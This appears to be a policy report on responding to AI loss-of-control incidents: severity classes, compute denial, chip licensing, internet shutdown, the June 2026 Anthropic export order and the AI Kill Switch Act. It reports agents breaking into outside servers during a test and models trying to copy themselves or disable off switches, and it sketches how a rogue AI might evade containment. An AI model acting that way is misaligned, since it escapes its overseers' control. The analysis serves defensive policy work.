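An agent could in principle copy the weights itself, but this is still hypothetical. In the published accounts of the 2026 incidents, agents took over outside servers, but the models behind them stayed where their operators had put them. Researchers have seen warning signs of the necessary skills, and Somani and colleagues list deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system copying itself without help) among them. A model that can copy itself in a test would still have to get past its developer's security, find computers large enough to run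 on, and keep paying for them or stealing access.

Copying a large model takes time, which gives the operator a chance to stop it. If the files total two terabytes, sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. OpenAI's responders began stopping test runs more than five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, so a theft that started with the alert could have finished before they acted. If the operator had limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the transfer would have needed about 18 days, and little more than 1% of it would have been complete when the responders began stopping runs.

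### Matching the response to the incident

Once a copy is out, the measures that might stop it affect more and more uninvolved people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three severity classes to keep the response in proportion. Responders can handle Class 0 incidents without significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, at most by disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 incidents justify such restrictions, and Class 2 incidents justify widespread emergency shutdowns. The Hugging Face incident would probably have been Class 0, because OpenAI could stop its agents without restricting anyone else's infrastructure.

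The framework also separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as trading programs reacting to each other faster than people can follow.

| Class | If the AI is resisting control | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools used against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
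| 1 | Network segmentation or shutdown, denial of computing power, a joint international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, national network segmentation, controls on computing power |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnection of infrastructure across borders |

Gruetzemacher recommends handling accidents with circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. If someone or something disables a circuit-breaker, the system it protects should disconnect. If an AI is resisting, however, people should authorise each step and keep it in force until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

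This distinction will be hard to use at the start of an incident, when motives are rarely clear, and Gruetzemacher's paper does not explain how to tell the two kinds of incident apart. Responders who are unsure could begin with a measure that is easy to reverse but that only a person can lift, so that it would not reset automatically while an adversarial system was still active.

Roughly, responders should move up a class only when the incident is doing as much damage as the response would. This sets a very high bar for Class 2, because Gruetzemacher expects such measures to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and warns that losing electricity could directly affect life-support equipment. The paper acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are vague. The step from Class 0 to Class 1 could be sudden, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is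 unlikely to be in only two or three.

### Denying a copy computers and connections

If a runaway copy rents computers from a cloud company, or a person rents them for it, the company can close the account and stop the machines. Cloud companies already record much of what they would need to find the copy. They collect data on chip type, hours of use, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

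Each cloud company sees only its own customers. If one company turns a customer away, the customer can go to another or split the work among several, so the companies have to tell each other quickly what they have found and agree in advance what evidence is enough to close an account. Identity checks on large customers would help, except against a copy that uses a stolen account.

Detection tools may also target the wrong activity. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but a runaway copy would only need to run a model, not train one. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work either, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how often a provider would find a runaway copy.

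Copies on privately owned machines are even harder to reach. Gruetzemacher warns that Class 1 measures assume the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, but a capable system might have spread to home computers and other consumer devices.

Even an incomplete search can gain time if it is hard for the remaining copies to spread. Suppose a search removes 99% of 10,000 copies. If the remaining 100 double in number every day, there will be more than 10,000 again within a week. If a shortage of computers lengthens the doubling time to a month, it will take almost seven months. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why responders should restrict access to computing power during the search rather than after it has failed.

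Network segmentation slows the spread by dividing a network into segments that operators can disconnect from each other, so a copy in one segment cannot easily reach the next. A country could do this between regions or industries, or at its borders. It works best early, while the copies are still in one segment. Later, copies on both sides of a break would keep running, and the break would only make it harder for them to coordinate. Services that depend on each other also need to be in the same segment. If a hospital is in one segment and its electronic patient records are in another, the break may do more harm to patients than to the AI.

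### Chips that need permission to run

Denying a copy computing power would be easier if the chips themselves required authorisation. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed this for the specialised chips used in AI data centres. Each chip would contain a security module that checks for an operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and if it expired, the module would stop the chip from working. The most immediate use was export control, since a smuggled chip would eventually become useless.

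Such a licence would be poorly suited to stopping a runaway AI. Because it authorises chips rather than programs, the authorities would have to know which chips the copy was using, and refusing to renew their licences would also stop everyone else's work on them. The copy could keep running until the current licence expired, which could be up to a week away if renewals were weekly. Hourly renewals would shorten the delay, but a fault at the licensing office could then halt every data centre within the hour. CNAS also aimed the plan mainly at data-centre chips, so a copy on home computers would be largely unaffected.

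Many chips already had some of the necessary features in 2024. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make those features secure enough, because commercial versions are not generally built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. More than two years later, Ansari still ranked enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of 20 mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work started today would therefore take about five and a half to eight years to have much effect, and older chips would keep running without a licence in the meantime.

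One design that Ansari reviews puts 10,000 tiny off-switches on each chip. They would take up little space, since each has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The difficulty is protecting so many switches from tampering when they are spread across the chip's surface.

The US Congress has since concentrated on finding chips rather than switching them off. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, focuses on locating chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier text of the bill saying that it must not be read as requiring a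 kill switch. One method in the bill would use a signal's travel time to estimate a chip's location to within about 50 miles. That could help the authorities find smuggled chips, but it would not reveal what was running on them.

The Act had not become law by mid-November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill. The semiconductor industry's trade group had called the Act's tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the group, had privately told him it could meet them. Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

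### Shutting down the internet

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do in a far worse emergency, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He considered only technical measures with worldwide reach that the United States might be able to carry out alone and quickly. His pessimistic findings therefore do not apply to local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre.

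One option is to shut down the internet so that copies can no longer spread or coordinate. The three places to attempt this are the system that chooses routes for data, the system that looks up domain names, and the buildings where networks connect.

Each network on the internet announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and data follows the routes these announcements create. The largest networks, called Tier 1 or backbone providers, can reach the whole internet through agreements with each other. If they all withdrew their announcements together, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. To make this happen, the US government would have to control nearly all these companies at once, but many are probably based abroad, and nobody publishes an official list. Monitoring systems would detect such a large change and probably trigger automatic attempts to reverse or filter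 it. If only the US providers withdrew their announcements, the country might cut itself off from the rest of the world, and copies elsewhere would keep running. Vermeer also doubts that a highly capable AI would stay cut off for long, since it might set up new routes through smaller networks.

The name system translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. At the top are 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers the name system the more practical target. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store the information they need to look up names, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. The greater weakness of this approach is that a program can use numerical addresses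 directly, so a shutdown would probably cause more trouble for people, who rarely know the addresses, than for the AI.

Exchange points are the buildings where networks connect their cables. Physically disconnecting them would be harder to get around, but there are more than 1,500 worldwide, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement. Satellites and companies' private links could still carry some data, so short messages between existing copies might get through, but copying several terabytes of weights would become much harder.

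Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to organise the search. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt financial systems, public safety services, traffic control, military operations and the industrial controls that run critical infrastructure. Vermeer expects massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being if nobody has prepared for it. His paper does not estimate deaths or financial costs.

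Hospitals, which are not among Gruetzemacher's examples, depend on several of these systems. He is concerned about shocks to pharmaceutical and medical supply chains, and thinks a digital outage lasting days could severely disrupt supply chains in general. A hospital with its own generator could keep its machines on but still run out of medicines if its suppliers could not take orders or payments.

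### Using AI against AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised AI that would spread through the same computers as the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Both are speculative, but Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and they should do less damage to infrastructure.

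A hunter has to be strong enough to beat an adversary that adapts, yet remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that no system could meet both requirements, because the restrictions that keep the hunter safe might also make it lose. But the hunter would have an advantage in computing power, since governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on whatever machines it could break into.

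Digital vermin have a similar problem. Their makers would want a kill switch to remove them after the emergency, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Without a switch, people might defeat the rogue AI but be unable to remove the vermin. Even vermin that worked as intended would take computing power from every machine they entered, possibly including those of hospitals and power companies.

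Gruetzemacher sees these tools as more useful for removing copies after containment than for stopping the spread, because they do not immediately cut off the power, computers or networks that the AI needs. But if the internet is shut down first, the tools cannot move between machines any more than the AI can. In the sequence Vermeer sketches, the tools are used before the internet shutdown.

### A nuclear pulse

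The most extreme of Vermeer's options is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead detonated above the atmosphere produces a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to create 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which can destroy small electronic components.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce the field about tenfold, which would leave roughly 50 volts in the same antenna. Large data centres may be particularly well shielded. But long power lines pick up a lot of energy, so the pulse might do more damage to the electricity grid than to the computers it was meant to destroy. Vermeer writes that setting off a pulse is probably the only way to learn its real effect.

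Covering a large area would take many warheads. One explosion produces a field above 75% of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States. To cover a tenth of the world's land, which totals about 150 million square kilometres, the number would be

(150,000,000 × 0.1) / 100,000 = 150.

The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between them.

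Other nuclear powers could mistake the first explosion for the start of a nuclear war and strike back. Even if they did not, people would lose the power, communications and computers they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI. The attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI's plans more than it hurt humanity's chances of survival. Vermeer thinks all the necessary conditions are extremely unlikely to hold. Cutting the power to the copies would be better if responders knew where they were. Otherwise, responders would have to attack much of the world.

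His paper is a preliminary look at a sample of options, and he calls for research into others. He concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The conclusion about coordination also depends partly on how he chose the options. He left out cooperation between countries because it takes too long to arrange in an emergency, but countries could arrange it beforehand.

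### Keeping copies from coming back

Ending an emergency may be harder than declaring one, because a rogue system could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which ensures it cannot restart. If responders restore the networks before removing the dormant copies, the system could restart and they may have to contain it again.

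No search can prove that the last copy is gone. According to Gruetzemacher, the surest method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and networks, but he thinks governments would be unlikely to do either unless the damage was already close to existential. They could instead restore services in stages, starting in a restricted "safe mode" while they check for activity by remaining copies. Hospitals and water systems could come back first, on networks that stay separate from the rest.

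Neutralisation in this sense is hardly possible when the weights are openly published, so responders would have to focus on the particular agent doing the damage, its stolen accounts and the machines it was using.

### Preparing before a crisis

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should become an emergency, and no common approach among AI companies to escalating warnings. A cloud company could receive an urgent request to disconnect thousands of customers and not know whether the evidence justified it. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments track computing resources and consider requiring incident reports.

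Some of this work has begun. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, published a playbook for officials preparing for a loss of control. In China, a national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

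International organisations could also prepare. Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that they can activate their own procedures without waiting for every government to agree. It suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to cover shocks caused by AI. This could help keep payments going during a partial network shutdown, but it would not give anyone control over a data centre.

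A useful exercise would have to include the companies that run the equipment, because their engineers would carry out the orders. It should also take away the participants' usual means of communication, because responders who shut down parts of the internet will need another way to reach each other and may lose access to contact lists stored online.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that people will still have food, medicine and electricity. A containment plan should therefore include emergency food supplies, backup power and spare stocks of medicines. Governments can start on these without waiting for new chips or agreeing on what a rogue AI is.

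## Government power to order a shutdown

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each stopped their own agents in the summer of 2026 without waiting for an order. If a company refused to stop its agents, US officials would have few quick ways to force it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut a runaway system's power at short notice. They would probably have to go to court, and even then the system might keep running. On-site backup power kept data centres going in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection.

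In June 2026, the government used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Six weeks later, two members of Congress introduced a bill to create a dedicated shutdown power.

### The June order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the models' release, in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

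The letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had also tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

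Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. These results are good evidence that the reported technique gave attackers little they did not already have. They are weaker evidence about what else someone might have got out of Fable 5 with more effort, though Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre later agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

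The government may also have acted because officials were worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Tech Policy Press mentions a report of this concern, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company. The directive was still unpublished in July, according to ISACA, an association of technology auditors, so outsiders could not check which concern had mattered most.

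The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Those rules let the department impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, immediately and without public consultation, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. He finds this legal basis plausible for model weights. But ordinary users never receive the weights, and it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

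The order lasted 18 days. Bove reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users could use Fable 5 again the next day.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security and technology firms that had hoped to use the new models to find and fix software flaws. Some of the inconvenience continued after the order ended, because Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Fable 5 passes these requests to an older model.

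Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. The government thus gained more influence over future releases without a new law from Congress. Only ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary reviews and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

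### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would apply to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power, priced at US cloud rates. The company would also have to offer the system to others, for example through an online service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

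The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, Anthropic would have had no duties for Fable 5 during its first months on the market, when people knew least about how it behaved. The department could avoid this by treating a company's successive models as one technology, but the bill does not say whether it should.

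A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, turning off one capability or moving customers who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

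- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

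None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would act through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA and would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. Such a check could catch a mistake like OpenAI's in July, when a version of its research model was still running after staff had reported the model family shut down.

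A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would have five days to reply, and if it did not, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a year's qualifying revenue after 25 days. The threat is much weaker for the largest developers, because a full year of maximum fines would total $7.3 billion, less than 1% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. The bill would also let the government ask a judge to make a company comply, and it might have to rely more on that power with these developers.

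In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, it must be reintroduced. Its prospects in the House could then improve, because Democrats will take control of the chamber and Lieu will chair their caucus. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that at an event on 1 December, Lieu predicted more hearings and votes on AI and announced a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure.

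### Two cases the Act might miss

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) states that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the Hugging Face attack and the June order. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and neither incident fits the draft's definitions well.

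| Condition in the bill | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's models in June |
|---|---|---|
| The company offers the system to others | No for the research model, yes for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes |
| The system earned $500 million in the previous calendar year | No, if each model counts separately | No, if each model counts separately |
| The event happened outside structured testing | Open to dispute | Unclear |
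| The event was one of the four kinds of incident | Probably | Probably not |

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a hacking test, so Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. Homeland Security could argue that the test did not extend beyond the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that its agents were still working on the test. The same question would arise over the incidents that Anthropic and AISI disclosed, which also all happened during tests.

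Some exemption is justified because developers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding what they are doing, and without an exemption every successful test could count as an incident. Congress could limit the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. It would also have to extend the bill to models that a company uses only internally, because OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the attack.

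Even with both changes, an emergency order would have come too late to stop the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI would then have had until 4 August to report it. The duty to maintain a working off switch might have helped more, by giving OpenAI a reason to find out beforehand how long it would take to stop every version of a model.

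The Act would probably not have authorised the June order, because it would let Homeland Security issue an order only after an incident "has occurred". Amazon's researchers had shown a way to get forbidden help from Fable 5, but the published accounts describe no death, large loss, sabotage or unintended goal. One of the bill's supporters, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says it would empower the government to act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but similar words appear in the text only where it covers the abilities companies should maintain.

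### Who should hold the switch

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill, notes that no law guarantees that the leading companies can shut down their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, compares the bill to brakes, which let people drive faster, and expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers for riskier work. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but their press release omits the question's wording. Public worry grew after the summer. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

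Frazier warns that it is still "dangerously unclear" when the government may use a shutdown switch. The bill names the official in charge and lists the possible measures, but it defines the triggers much more loosely. An unintended act counts only if it kills ten people or costs $100 million, but a system that pursues an unintended goal counts even if it harms nobody. A billing assistant that removed its own spending limit might qualify. Orders must be proportionate, which should prevent a full shutdown in such a case, but officials would still have a reason to intervene. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), CISA would write rules on which incidents count. However, the 13 July draft would have the department update only the definitions of covered companies and systems.

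Loose triggers for a shutdown order matter more if critics are right that politicians would abuse the power. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The June order gives this worry some support. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to apply them to other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. CEPA, a Washington research institute, notes that the US and UK governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, asks whether officials now have a kill switch every time someone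 reports a vulnerability. None of this proves a political motive, because the government also had a report from a credible partner.

Supporters can reply that the bill would constrain officials more than export law did in June. Officials would need an incident that fits the list, and they would have to report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company challenged it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Days before the June letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with outside assessment of the risk and protection against political favouritism.

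The bill only partly meets those conditions. It does not require an outside assessment, and all four officials involved in an order serve under the president. It also leaves export law unchanged, so a future administration could avoid the Act's conditions by sending another letter like the one in June. Congress would have to restrict that route as well to make the new safeguards reliable.

Critics also warn that an attacker could seize the switch. Slashdot reported this concern in 2024 about a proposal for chips that a regulator could disable remotely, and the researchers who proposed them acknowledged that criminals might target the mechanism. The Kill Switch Act carries less of this risk because it gives the government no remote control. Homeland Security would send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out. An attacker would have to break into the company's controls or trick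 its staff with a forged order. But a company that can stop every copy of a model with one command also makes it easier for an intruder to do so. The company could require two people to approve a full shutdown and confirm any government order through a separate channel. The bill includes neither precaution, but CISA could add them to the voluntary standards it would have to publish within 180 days.

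The AI system might interfere with the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators, then dismisses the scenario as science fiction and a poor basis for policy. But Semafor reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable off switches. Under the bill, such interference would be grounds for a shutdown order, but a second order would not help if the company could not carry out the first. The company needs a switch that works even if the model interferes, and the bill leaves the design to later rules.

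Many dangerous systems would be beyond the reach of any US order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI, though they think the United States could regulate it better at home. Anthropic's own tests in June support their first point. Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5, so withdrawing Fable 5 did not take that ability away from attackers. The bill may also not cover developers that only post their weights for download, because it applies to companies that offer a system through an online service or something similar. Even if it did, a shutdown order could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

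In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu proposes starting with "the advanced closed-weight models", which he says are already hacking other companies without authorisation. Control over those systems is worth having even if others remain out of reach, though it would matter less if openly published models became as capable.

Other countries face the reverse problem, because they depend on American systems they cannot control. Some Europeans took the June order as a sign that Washington could switch off their AI at will. Christakis replies in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was probably a response to a security problem, proportionate or not, and was not aimed at Europe. Even if that was the motive, European users still lost access. In September the British government rejected calls for a kill switch of its own. Hale (2026),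 *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, takes its title from the objection that a British switch would do nothing about powerful systems built in the United States.

### Rules in the states, Europe and China

US states have so far concentrated on reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the same deadline as the Kill Switch Act. The deadline shortens to 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 does not require an off switch, although an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one had Governor Gavin Newsom not vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

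Congress might override some of these rules. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal standard, but Broadband Breakfast found no revised bill text by the end of the month. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

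The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. People overseeing high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for systems of this kind. The Commission can also ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market, and can fine a company that refuses. This power is the closest European equivalent to the American bill, but it covers sales within the EU and would not necessarily stop a developer from running the model internally.

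China's 2023 rules on generative AI let officials order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct violations. Providers must also stop producing illegal content when they find it and act against users who break the law with their services. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China and were written mainly to regulate content, so they would be poorly suited to an agent that escaped from a company's internal test.

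## What isolation and shutdown cost

Isolation is a burden every day, because agents with less access get less done and staff have to prepare whatever the agents can no longer fetch. Keeping the option to shut a system down adds little burden until someone uses it, but then work stops at once, sometimes for people who had nothing to do with the incident. An operator who spends less on isolation may need more shutdowns.

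### Work that needs a live connection

Agents mainly use the internet to look things up, install software and take actions through other services, such as booking a flight. Stored copies can often replace a live connection for the first two, but actions like booking a flight require one.

*HyWe* (2026) compares an agent that searches the web for answers with one that operates websites directly, by clicking and filling in fields. Both agents solved 44 of the tasks, the searching agent alone solved another 16, and the operating agent alone solved another 18. Allowing only search would therefore have lost 18 of the 78 tasks that at least one agent solved, or 23%. Nearly all of those 18 depended on interacting with a site, and the searching agent often failed on them because it could not reach content that changes as a visitor uses the page. On the tasks that both agents solved, however, operating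 websites typically used 1.9 to 9 times as many resources as search, depending on the measure.

Software is easier to store than a booking system, but somebody has to prepare it. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is a coding test built from real projects, each of which had to run with its libraries already installed. An agent installed the missing packages and compilers, and the researchers kept a project only if its tests gave the same results five times in a row. For three of the four kinds of task, about 2,000 of the initial 10,800 or so candidates remained after this stage. Many of the projects relied on old libraries that are no longer available, so a company preparing a sandbox for its own current software should do much better. It would still have to repeat some of the work whenever a library changed.

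### What web access adds to performance

Chen and colleagues measured the value of web access for coding by giving eight models the same 500 tasks with and without tools for searching the web and reading pages. They blocked pages that contained the original solutions.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday jobs such as comparing products and planning trips. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 of these jobs with different kinds of access. In the most restricted version, the agent could search the web but its own programs could not connect to anything, while in the least restricted, those programs could connect freely.

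A third comparison uses *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Claude Mythos Preview answered them once without tools and once with tools that included web search and code execution.

| Test | Score with less access | Score with more access | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondSWE, average of eight models | 41.7 | 43.4 | Web search and page reading |
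| EverydayBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.4 | 79.0 | Free network access on top of search |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | Web search, running code and other tools |

The coding result suggests that isolation need not reduce performance much if the software is already installed. Seven of the eight models improved with web access, but the average gain was less than two points. Across 32 comparisons (eight models on four kinds of task), scores rose in 20 and fell in ten. Models gained most on scientific software, where they needed specialist knowledge. On other tasks, they sometimes found advice for the wrong version of a library and followed it.

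Cutting agents off from the web could reduce their performance more as they get better at using it. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could already search the web. When they explicitly told it to make search part of its work, its score rose from 48.5 to 56.7.

In EverydayBench, the time limit affected the agent's score more than the kind of network access did. With free access but 15 minutes per step instead of 50, the agent scored 73.5. The difference between a search service and free access is small enough to be chance with only 25 jobs. No version was fully offline, so the result supports replacing an open connection with a search service, but not removing access altogether.

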